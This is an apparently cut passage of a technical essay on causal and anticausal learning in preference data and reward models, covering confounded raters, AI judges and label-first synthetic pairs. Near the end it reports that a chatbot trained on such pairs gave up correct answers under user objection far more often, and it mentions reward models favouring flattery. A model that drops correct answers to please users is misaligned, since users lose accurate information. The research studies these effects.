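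That could be because translated text is simpler. In *Original or Translated?*, Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022) built a larger corpus of this kind and found that translated text always had a smaller vocabulary than original text in the same language. Accurate estimates for each text alone would have offset this, but the experiment's estimates are too small to do so. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for independent mechanisms.

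### An experiment with a cipher

Jin and colleagues also created data whose causal direction they could choose. They encrypted English sentences with ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original, so the two texts are symmetrical. They then made one text the effect by adding noise to it. They hid or reordered some words, moved the end of a sentence to its beginning, or inserted random characters, each with a probability of 5%.

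They trained models to translate in both directions, with and without unlabeled text. When they used unlabeled text, they also trained the models to restore corrupted versions of its sentences. The scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches a reference text.

| Effect (the noisy text) | Task | Labeled data only | Gain from unlabeled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Causal | 19.20 | 1.84 |
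| Cipher | Anticausal | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| English | Causal | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| English | Anticausal | 7.97 | 38.01 |

Unlabeled text helped the anticausal models far more than the causal ones, and it hardly mattered which text was the effect. With unlabeled text, the anticausal models reached about 46 points, while the causal models stayed at about 21.

Some of this difference probably comes from the design. A causal model has to predict a text that contains random noise, which limits its score however much data it has. An anticausal model has to recover the clean text, and training it to restore corrupted sentences prepares it well for that. The experiment shows that direction can matter a great deal when the method suits it, but the 38-point gain doesn't indicate how much unlabeled text would help with an ordinary task.

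### Surveys of published results

Jin and colleagues collected published results on semi-supervised learning, 55 from causal tasks and 50 from anticausal tasks. They recorded how much each semi-supervised model improved on a comparable model trained only on labeled data. The average gain was 0.04 points for causal tasks and 1.70 for anticausal ones (p = 0.011).

The causal gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.23 points, about twice the 2.05 of the anticausal gains. If the causal gains followed a bell curve, about a third of them would exceed the average anticausal gain. A 95% confidence interval for the average causal gain runs from roughly −1.1 to 1.2 points, so these results don't rule out a modest benefit.

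The causal and anticausal tasks also differ in their outputs. Most of the causal tasks require a structured output, such as a summary, a parse tree or a tag for every word, while the typical anticausal task requires one label for a whole text. Texts with the same label often share vocabulary and form clusters, which a semi-supervised method can exploit whether the label came before or after the text. The effect of this clustering can't be separated from the effect of causal direction in the survey's results.

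The way the papers were selected may also have affected the difference. They came largely from a review of the field and from leaderboards, which tend to list successful methods. That alone would raise both averages, but failures may have been more likely to be published for causal tasks, since several of the negative results that Jin and colleagues cite are about tagging and parsing. Jin and colleagues warn of selection bias and say that unequal research effort across tasks may have exaggerated the difference.

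The survey also predates today's large language models. Many of its methods are much older, such as self-training, in which a model labels new examples and then learns from its own labels. One newer method trains a model on its main task and on language modelling at the same time. If that counts as semi-supervised learning, so does pretraining a modern language model on unlabeled text, which helps with summarising and parsing as well as classification. This benefit is consistent with the theory, but it means a developer can't use the average of 0.04 to predict what more unlabeled text would add to a pretrained reward model.

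The results on domain adaptation are harder to interpret. In these studies, developers adapted a model to a new domain using a small amount of labeled data from that domain. The average gain over the unadapted model was 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). Jin and colleagues take this as support for the theory, because adaptation should be easier if the rule for the labels stays the same.

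However, a large gain from adaptation can also mean that the old model did badly in the new domain. Suppose a parser's accuracy drops from 90% to 88% in a new domain, and adaptation raises it to 89%. A tagger's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, and adaptation raises it to 70%. The tagger gains ten times as much, although its old rule carried over much worse. If causal rules are stable, a causal model should often do well in a new domain without adaptation and have little to gain. To test this, the survey would need to report how much accuracy each model lost in the new domain before adaptation. The survey also left out translation studies that deal with unknown words, because the mechanism may differ for such words, and this may have removed some counterexamples.

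### Translation in both directions

Translation allows a fairer comparison, because the task stays the same when the causal direction changes. Ni and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of data from each direction. The scores for German-to-English translation were as follows.

| Training data | Test: German originals (causal) | Test: English originals (anticausal) |
|---|---|---|
| German originals only | 31.3 | 27.1 |
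| Half of each | 30.9 | 34.5 |
| English originals only | 24.7 | 35.9 |

A model trained in one direction loses several points when tested in the other, while a model trained on both directions does nearly as well on each test as the better of the two. When the training and test directions matched, the anticausal model scored higher than the causal one, although Jin and colleagues had suggested that causal learning is usually easier. The two tests contain different texts, so this comparison of difficulty is only rough. After adjusting for sentence length and content, Ni and colleagues estimate that causal direction can change the score by up to 12.25 points.

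They also tested whether unlabeled data improves translation between English and French and between English and German. They started with models trained on equal amounts of data from both directions. For self-training, the models translated unlabeled sentences from the input language and then learned from their own translations. This raised the score by an average of 2.2 points in the causal direction, where the test inputs were originals, and 1.7 points in the anticausal direction, where they were translations. The gain was larger in the causal direction in all four cases, contrary to the prediction.

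This test is confounded because the unlabeled sentences were originals and so resembled the causal test inputs. A proper test of anticausal learning would need unlabeled translations. Still, unlabeled causes added about two points, which is hard to reconcile with a strict claim that they are useless in practice.

Back-translation fits the theory better. In this method, a model translates unlabeled sentences in the output language back into the input language to produce the inputs. The average gain was 2.0 points in the causal direction and 2.9 in the anticausal one. In anticausal learning, the outputs are the causes. Having more of them improves the estimate of P(Y), which is part of the formula for P(Y|X). Ni and colleagues explain the results of both methods more simply, saying that extra data helps most when its direction matches that of the test data.

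### Causal features in new domains

The best evidence on robustness comes from tabular data rather than text, and it is less favourable to causal learning. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They sorted the features of each task by their likely causal relation to the label. In the diabetes task, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because it can contribute to diabetes, but diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain.

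Nastl and Hardt found no task where a model that used only causes coped better with a new domain, even though it should if causal relations are more stable. Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both old and new domains in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less between domains. In the five tasks that included effects of the label, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain, although a model with effects alone sometimes did very badly there.

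Part of the explanation is that the strict selection leaves out many real causes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same grouping of features and reported average accuracies across data sets. With XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with only the strictly causal features, 76.7% when the arguably causal ones were added, and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all the improvement came from features that may well be causes. For three of the other four methods, adding the remaining features made accuracy in new domains slightly worse.

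Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in this kind of data, and they don't think their results contradict the theory itself. A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025), looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. The relation to the label was unstable for many of the supposedly causal features and stable for many of the others. This suggests that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that there were unmeasured confounders.

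Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the point with a simulation in which

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is the strength of their relation to y. During training, s is 1. If the noise and each feature in r have variance 1, and all are independent of one another and of x, the average squared errors in a new domain are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²|b|²

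causal feature only: 1 + s²|b|².

If s stays at 1, using all the features is better. If s becomes −1, as in one of the paper's tests, the model with all the features has the larger error, 1 + 4|b|² compared with 1 + |b|². The two errors are equal at s = ½, so in this example, discarding the other features reduces the error only if their relation to y weakens by more than half or reverses.

Such large changes may be rare in the usual tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks don't include the harmful changes in spurious cues that they are supposed to test. Averages can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling different kinds of examples can make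 accuracy on new data appear to rise reliably with accuracy on familiar data. A reward model that relies on flattery, for instance, could do well on average and still fail on prompts where the more flattering response isn't the better one.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounders that differ between domains. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The relation between income and food stamps then varies with policy, even if income is a cause of receiving them. In that case, features that carry information about the confounder can help, whether or not they are causes.

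To support this, they measured how much the data changed between domains in eight data sets. Their figures for the change in P(Y|X) are about 2 in seven of them, which can't be right, since a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. The figure can also be worked out from their other measurements. If E is the domain and I measures how much information two things share, then

I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E).

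For food stamps, this gives 0.030 + 0.126 − 0.108 = 0.048, compared with the published 2.118. Across the eight data sets, the results range from 0.02 to 0.42. If the other measurements are accurate, the rule for the labels did change between domains, but by much less than the published figures.

These studies compare sets of features within a task, so they can't show whether causal tasks are more robust than anticausal ones. Reddy and colleagues count 11 of the 16 tasks as running from the features to the label, and in the other five, only a small minority of the features are effects of the label. Missing causes are also a problem for reward models, because a verdict depends on the rater as well as the text, and a reward model normally sees only the text. If a developer hires raters with different tastes, P(Y|X) can change even though the text still causes the verdict.

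## Raters who compare two chatbot answers

When a rater compares two finished answers, the text causes the label. The graph that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw for this case places the two hidden rewards between them:

prompt, first answer → first reward → label ← second reward ← prompt, second answer

Papers on this kind of data don't use the terms causal and anticausal learning, but a reward model trained on it learns in the causal direction. The theory therefore predicts that unlabeled answers don't help and that the rule linking answers to labels still holds when the answers change. Both predictions can fail if the raters wrote the prompts themselves, and neither covers a change of raters.

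### What the comparisons can identify

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference data like a medical trial, with the texts as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Let x be a prompt and a and b two answers. L(x; a, b) is the label that a rater would give to this combination, where 1 means that a wins. Each rater has such a potential label for every combination of texts, but the data contains only the label for the combination the rater actually read. The reward model has to predict the others, which is possible under three assumptions:

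- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the rater's potential label for the texts they read. This would fail if, for instance, the verdict also depended on the pair the rater judged just before.
- **No unobserved confounding.** A rater's potential labels are independent of which texts the rater receives. Assigning texts to raters at random guarantees this.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of texts has some chance of appearing.

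It then follows that

E[L(x; a, b)] = E[L(x; a, b) | the rater read x, a, b] = E[L | x, a, b].

The first step holds because, without confounding, the raters who read these texts are typical of all raters. The second step follows from consistency, and positivity ensures that some raters read these texts. The last expression is an average of recorded labels, so a developer can estimate it.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this average is also σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). Call it p. Inverting σ gives

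r(x, a) − r(x, b) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The recorded labels therefore determine the difference between the two rewards, though not their overall level.

### Features that always occur together

Positivity can't hold for text, because any data set lacks almost all possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the assumption to features of the text, such as the prompt's topic and the answer's correctness, tone and length. They assume that rewards depend only on these features and that every combination of features has some chance of appearing, the condition they call latent positivity. The developer can then predict the verdict on a new pair from old pairs with the same features.

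Correlated features undermine this. Suppose work-related prompts always get formal answers and casual prompts always get informal ones. Both answers in a pair then have the same tone, so the comparisons can't show whether anyone would like an informal answer to a work question. Preferences from one topic also may not carry over to another. People want a summary to be more concise than a short story, so a reward model can't learn the right length for summaries from comparisons of stories.

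Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated cause a milder form of the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a data set in which each answer has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. They set the reward to a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score and labeled each pair accordingly. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two features and trained a small network on top of a fixed language model, without giving it the scores. They tested the network on new pairs with the same correlation as in training and, separately, on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

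| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, conflicting features | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The conflicting pairs are harder even for the model trained without any correlation, probably because the two features partly cancel out. The correlation itself accounts for the further drop from 64.5% to 57.8%. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the share of training pairs with conflicting features is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This share falls from 50% at ρ = 0 to 14% at ρ = 0.9, which leaves the model few examples that show which feature matters more. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

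The labeling rule was the same formula throughout, so this was a pure covariate shift. Accuracy dropped because the estimate was poor where training data was scarce, a failure that Schölkopf and colleagues warned about.

### When the rater wrote the prompt

Many companies collect comparisons from users who wrote the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add a variable C for anything about the user that affects both the prompt and the judgment. In their example of the doctors who like jargon, C is expertise.

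Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of users are experts. Experts ask technical questions 80% of the time and other users 10% of the time. Given a technical question, experts prefer the answer with jargon 90% of the time and other users 20% of the time. Out of 100 questions, experts then ask 16 technical ones and other users ask 8. Two thirds of the technical questions come from experts, so the answer with jargon wins 67% of those comparisons. If the developer instead gave technical questions to randomly chosen users, the answer with jargon would win only 34%.

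The 67% is the right prediction for the same users asking their own questions, but the wrong estimate of what people in general prefer. It also becomes outdated when the mix of users changes. If half the users are experts, for example, 45% of questions are technical, and the answer with jargon wins 82% of the comparisons on those questions.

In this example, the distribution of prompts and the rule for predicting the label both depend on the share of experts. They are therefore no longer independent, so unlabeled prompts can be informative. If s is the share of experts, the share of technical questions is 0.1 + 0.7s. A developer who knows the other rates and finds that 45% of new prompts are technical can infer that s is 50% and raise the prediction from 67% to 82% without any new labels. This is an inference from the theory, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't discuss unlabeled data.

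The correction can also go wrong. Suppose the share of experts is still 20%, but a health scare has led other users to ask more technical questions, so that technical questions again make up 45% of the total. Experts then write only 16 of every 45 technical questions, and the answer with jargon wins 45% of the time, so the developer should have lowered the prediction instead of raising it.

A more general argument comes from Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*. They consider a list of input features x, an outcome y and a hidden common cause z with variance 1:

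x = zu + noise, y = w·x + cz + noise.

The vector w contains the true effects of the features, u describes how z affects the features, and c is the direct effect of z on the outcome. If the noise in x is independent across features with variance 1, a regression of y on x does not find w but

w + c u / (1 + |u|²).

The second term is the distortion from confounding. It points along u, which is also the direction in which the inputs vary most, so unlabeled inputs are enough to find the line it lies along, but not its size or sign, which depend on c. Without confounding, there would be no reason for the regression result to line up with the inputs like this, and Janzing and Schölkopf use such alignments to estimate how much confounding there is. With other kinds of noise, the alignment takes a different form.

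This model fits ratings of single answers better than comparisons. If experts gave higher scores to everything, the term cz would be the same for both answers in a comparison and would cancel out. A confounder distorts comparisons only if it changes which features a user prefers, as expertise does with jargon.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) shows roughly how strongly users and prompts are linked in practice. Its participants came from many countries, wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers to each. The researchers sorted the prompts into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted the choice of topic. They found a significant relation in 11% of cases, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people, for instance, talked more about elections and travel. But in 84% of small groups of similar prompts, the people who wrote them were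 at least as diverse as a random sample would be. People also disagreed about answers to the same prompt, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked. So C has both effects in this data, although demographic traits affect the prompts only moderately. Expertise or a user's purpose may have a stronger effect.

A reward model's scores can also depend on cues about who wrote a prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which a reward model scored identical answers under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic attribute. Answers that a language model had written for the "white" version scored 0.331 points higher under that version than under the "black" one. Answers written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, but by only 0.153 points. The average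 of the two gaps, 0.242, is a general preference for one prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Half the difference between the gaps, 0.089, is a bonus for answers that match the version of the prompt they were written for. This bonus does affect such comparisons, so it can influence a chatbot trained against the reward model. We would expect this result if prompt writers' preferences had left traces in the training data, but the test doesn't show where the bonus came from.

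### An experiment with conflicting objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment uses HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The prompts also differ between the halves, because many in the harmlessness half are attempts to provoke harmful answers. The rater's objective is therefore correlated with the type of prompt, as expertise is in the medical example.

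To separate the objective from the type of prompt, the researchers needed labels for the missing combinations, such as the more helpful answer to a harmful request. They took these from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which had added synthetic labels to the data set. They then built training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the share where the objective matched the type of prompt ranged from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (as in the original data).

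They compared three reward models, all of which received the rater's objective as an input. The basic model added the objective to the text. The two-headed model computed a shared representation of the text, then applied a separate scoring rule for each objective. The adversarial model was the same, except that training also penalised it if a second network could guess the objective from the shared representation. This penalty was meant to remove information about the type of prompt. The table gives each model's accuracy on new comparisons.

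| Objective matches prompt type in training | Mismatched test pairs: basic | Two-headed | Adversarial | Matched test pairs: basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

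As the confounding grew, all three models did worse on the mismatched pairs and slightly better on the matched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would miss the problem. The adversarial method helped most at 80% and 90% confounding, where the training data still included some mismatched examples. At 100%, it did slightly worse than the basic model, so it couldn't make up for the missing examples.

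The matched pairs have human labels and the mismatched pairs have synthetic ones, so the gap between the two halves of the table may partly reflect the source of the labels. Comparisons within a column are safer. The experiment is also easier than the real problem because the models were given each rater's objective, so it mainly tests what happens when some combinations of objective and prompt are rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually can't observe the objective, and they suggest asking users to explain their choices.

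### An AI judge in the rater's place

Developers often have a language model judge the answers instead of a person. This doesn't change the causal direction, because the answers exist before the judgment and editing them can change the verdict. Using an AI judge also removes the confounding described above, because the judge didn't write the user's prompt.

AI judges differ from human raters mainly in that developers can question them as often as they like. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five language models judged each pair of answers under three sets of criteria and in both orders, which gave 30 judgments per pair. The researchers also calculated the probability of each verdict from the judge's output, so they didn't have to estimate it from repeated votes. A developer can find nearly any of an AI judge's potential labels by changing the texts and asking again, whereas most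 of a human rater's potential labels remain unknown.

However, each AI judge is a separate mechanism, and replacing one with another changes P(label | text). Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge the same 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write prompts and vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots. They measured each judge's agreement with the users' votes by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts. The third column of the table, derived from their rank correlations, shows how many of the 36 pairs of chatbots each judge ranked in the opposite order to the users.

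| Judge | Kappa | Pairs of chatbots in opposite order | Same result in both answer orders | Same result in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 83% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 79% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 86% | 100% |

All the judges read the same texts, so the differences between their verdicts can't come from covariate shift. A reward model trained on GPT-6 Luna's verdicts would probably learn a different standard from one trained on Gemini's.

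The low kappas don't necessarily mean that the judges were wrong. Han and Kim left out comparisons that users had called a tie, but the judges could still declare ties, and these counted as disagreements. Each human label was also a single vote. When the three cheaper judges all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, although independent disagreements would coincide only 3.5% of the time. Han and Kim point out that a bias the judges share or erratic votes could explain this. Another possible reason, based on the confounding graph, is that the users knew what they wanted from their own prompts and the judges had only the text.

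AI judges can also introduce a confounder. If a company trains the judge and the chatbot on similar data, that data is a common cause of the answer and the verdict. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured chatbots from their own companies more than the users did, but Haiku rated its own company's chatbots lower than the users did.

Results on HH-RLHF suggest that reward models and AI judges can share a standard that differs from the human one. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model that, even after training on this data set, preferred the answer that human raters had rejected in 26% of pairs. They also had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers as helpful or harmless, and derived its preferences from these labels. This gave no preference in 73% of pairs. In the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with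 them both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. Some of the human labels in the second group may be mistakes. Either way, a reward model might fit an AI judge's labels more easily than human ones, but that wouldn't prove that the AI judge's labels are closer to what people want.

### New raters and new instructions

Replacing one group of people with another can have the same effect as replacing an AI judge. The clearest evidence comes from studies in which different groups rate the same texts. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers from a shared set of 1,761 prompts and answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated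 them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The percentages come from a statistical model of ratings on a five-point scale, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the ratings themselves. When several people rated the same answer, their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, counting even one-point differences.

Studies in which people choose their own topics are harder to interpret. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two chatbots at once and pick the better one. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Older and younger people may have different standards, but they may also have asked about different things. *The PRISM Alignment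 Dataset* describes the same difficulty. One chatbot ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, but rankings also depended on whether people discussed controversial topics.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters disagree and the data covers all pairs of answers equally, a standard reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another one. In their example, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions has mostly wealthy customers. Most of them don't want to read about grants for poor students, so the reward model gives answers about grants a low score, even though a minority needs the information badly.

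Suppose there are only two possible answers and 20% of raters prefer the one about grants. Its reward relative to the other is then log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If the developer recruits new raters and 60% of them prefer it, its relative reward becomes log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the ranking reverses even though neither text has changed. Weighting the old comparisons to resemble new prompts, the usual remedy for covariate shift, wouldn't correct this. The developer needs labels from the new raters or a record of who gave the old ones.

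Changing the instructions can change the labels as much as changing the raters can. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on the two halves of HH-RLHF. They tested how often each model gave the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt the higher score. They also tested how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

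| Raters' instruction | Picks the more helpful answer | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more helpful answer | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Choose the less harmful answer | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both halves combined | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The prompts in the two halves also differ, so the instructions may not explain the whole contrast. To detect such hidden differences between raters, the researchers trained a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

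Raters may change their standard over time even under the same instructions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could affect raters' state of mind for long periods and so shift their labels, but presents this as a risk to test for, not a measured effect.

A developer can check for all of these changes by having the new raters judge some of the old pairs. Because the texts are the same, a systematic difference in the labels means that the standard has changed. Raters normally disagree to some extent, as InstructGPT's contractors did, so the developer should compare the disagreement between old and new raters with the disagreement among the old ones.

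## Answer pairs whose winner is fixed before the text is written

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often produce preference data without asking anyone to judge it. They decide which answer will win, then have a language model write a good answer for the winner and a worse one for the loser. The label helps cause the text, so the reward model learns in the anticausal direction. Unlabeled pairs produced the same way should therefore help it learn, and the rule it has learned can become wrong when the answers are written in a new way. The reward model may also learn signs of how the answers were produced instead of their quality, a prediction that follows from working out which reward fits such data best.

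### The reward that fits best

For a given prompt, let p₊(y) be the chance that the process for winners writes the answer y, and p₋(y) the chance that the process for losers writes it. Suppose the two processes run independently and the answers appear in random order. For a pair of answers a and b, Bayes' rule gives the odds

P(a wins) / P(b wins) = p₊(a) p₋(b) / (p₋(a) p₊(b)).

The log-odds are therefore s(a) − s(b), where

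s(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)).

This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model with s as the reward. The best-fitting reward measures how much more likely the winners' process was than the losers' process to write a given text. Quality raises the reward only to the extent that the two processes differ in quality, and any other difference between them affects the reward too.

Suppose a model writes safe answers 90% of the time when told to be harmless and 10% of the time when told to be harmful. Whether or not the answer is safe, it uses a bulleted list 60% of the time when told to be harmless and 30% when told to be harmful. The ideal reward model scores a safe answer 4.4 points higher than an unsafe one, but it also adds 1.25 points for a list, because (0.6/0.3) × (0.7/0.4) = 3.5 and log 3.5 = 1.25. If two answers are equally safe and only one has a list, the one with the list gets a 78% chance of winning.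 This is the right prediction of the label, even though a rater who cares only about safety would be indifferent.

### Contrasting instructions

In *RLCD*'s data, the instruction fixes the label. The method has two rules for writing the instructions. The "good" instruction should be more likely to produce the desired quality, and the two should be worded as similarly as possible, so that the answers differ little in other ways. In the example, the second rule is meant to bring the 60% and the 30% closer together. It can't guarantee this, since a model may well write its harmful answers in a more casual style.

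The labels can also be wrong about quality, even though each one correctly records which instruction the model received. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that language models sometimes misunderstand instructions and that their output is partly random, so the "good" answer isn't always the better one.

One experiment in *RLCD* compares the two causal directions on the same texts. The researchers kept the pairs but replaced the labels with a language model's judgments of the finished answers, which reverses the direction from label → text to text → label. They trained one chatbot with each set of labels and asked GPT-4 which chatbot gave better answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the chatbot trained with the original labels.

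| Model that wrote and judged the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

The smaller model was much better at writing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling them apart afterwards. With the larger model, this advantage disappeared or reversed. Label-first data is therefore most attractive when no competent judge is available, and judges have improved considerably since 2023.

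### A larger model's answer as the winner

The size of the model that writes an answer can also fix the label. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt to two models from the same family and labelled the larger model's answer the winner. They used the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward is proportional to the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained chatbot and its probability under the starting one.

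Training on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer always beat a 1.5-billion-parameter one's raised an 8-billion-parameter chatbot's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the chatbot's original preference data, in which GPT-4o had scored answers from much larger models, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the new pairs, and training on its labels gave 62.9. Here too the texts were the same and only the source of the labels changed, but this time the change made little difference.

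However, a higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the labels were right. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs from one model's solutions to maths problems. A chatbot that scored about 71.1% before training scored between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, however they combined correct and incorrect solutions. The score rose even when an incorrect solution was labelled the winner over a correct one. Lee and colleagues suggest that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. But the direction of the labels did matter in one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, where reversing them turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7.

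Developers have used the recipe on a large scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models trained partly on "high-contrast" preference pairs. The data for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot included 125,000 pairs in which the winning answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the losing answer from one with 0.6 billion. Another 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 models, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

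### How the marks of a recipe predict the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single feature of the text, such as the use of bullet points, predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. Let p_c be the share of the winning model's answers that have the feature and p_r the share of the losing model's answers. If p_c is larger, the best rule is to pick the answer with the feature and to guess when both or neither have it. The rule's accuracy is

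p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy, because the gap between them stays the same. An average over all prompts can hide that gap. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its letters, while the smaller model does the opposite. Headings then don't predict the winner overall, but a reward model that detects the topic can use them to pick the winner 80% of the time.

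Weak marks also add up. If a mark appears in 60% of winners and 40% of losers, judging by that mark alone is right only 60% of the time. With 25 such marks, all independent, choosing the answer that has more of them is right about 93% of the time.

Curci and colleagues tested this on answers to school maths problems. They described each answer by 11 features of its formatting, such as bold type and hash signs, and left out its length and content. A simple classifier then used these features to separate winners from losers. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random winner above a random loser, was 83% for two OLMo 2 models whose answers were about equally long, and 100% for another pair of models, which the researchers chose as an extreme case.

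Curci and colleagues also found that chatbots trained on pairs from two fixed models did worse than chatbots trained on judged answers from many models. One small OLMo 2 chatbot gained 4.8 points on average from the judged data and lost 0.1 from the fixed pairs. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, which include a larger OLMo 2 chatbot that scored as well with fixed pairs as with judged ones. The two studies used different models to write the pairs and trained different chatbots on them, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Curci and colleagues didn't retrain with different formatting, so they haven't shown that the formatting caused the poor results.

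One indirect remedy that has been tested is to draw the answers from nine models and use benchmark scores to decide which model's answer wins. Compared with fixed pairs, this raised the average gain for three of four chatbots, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points for a Gemma model, but it didn't match the gain from judged data. The larger pool makes it harder to recognise winners by one model's habits, but not by habits that all strong models share, such as writing longer answers.

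Some differences between two models can't be seen in any single answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a chatbot gives up a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the user objects. The Olmo 3 chatbot did this about 12% of the time before DPO. After training on new pairs in which the large Qwen model's answer was labeled the winner over the small one's, it did so 35% of the time. When the labels on those pairs were reversed, it did so 0.6% of the time.

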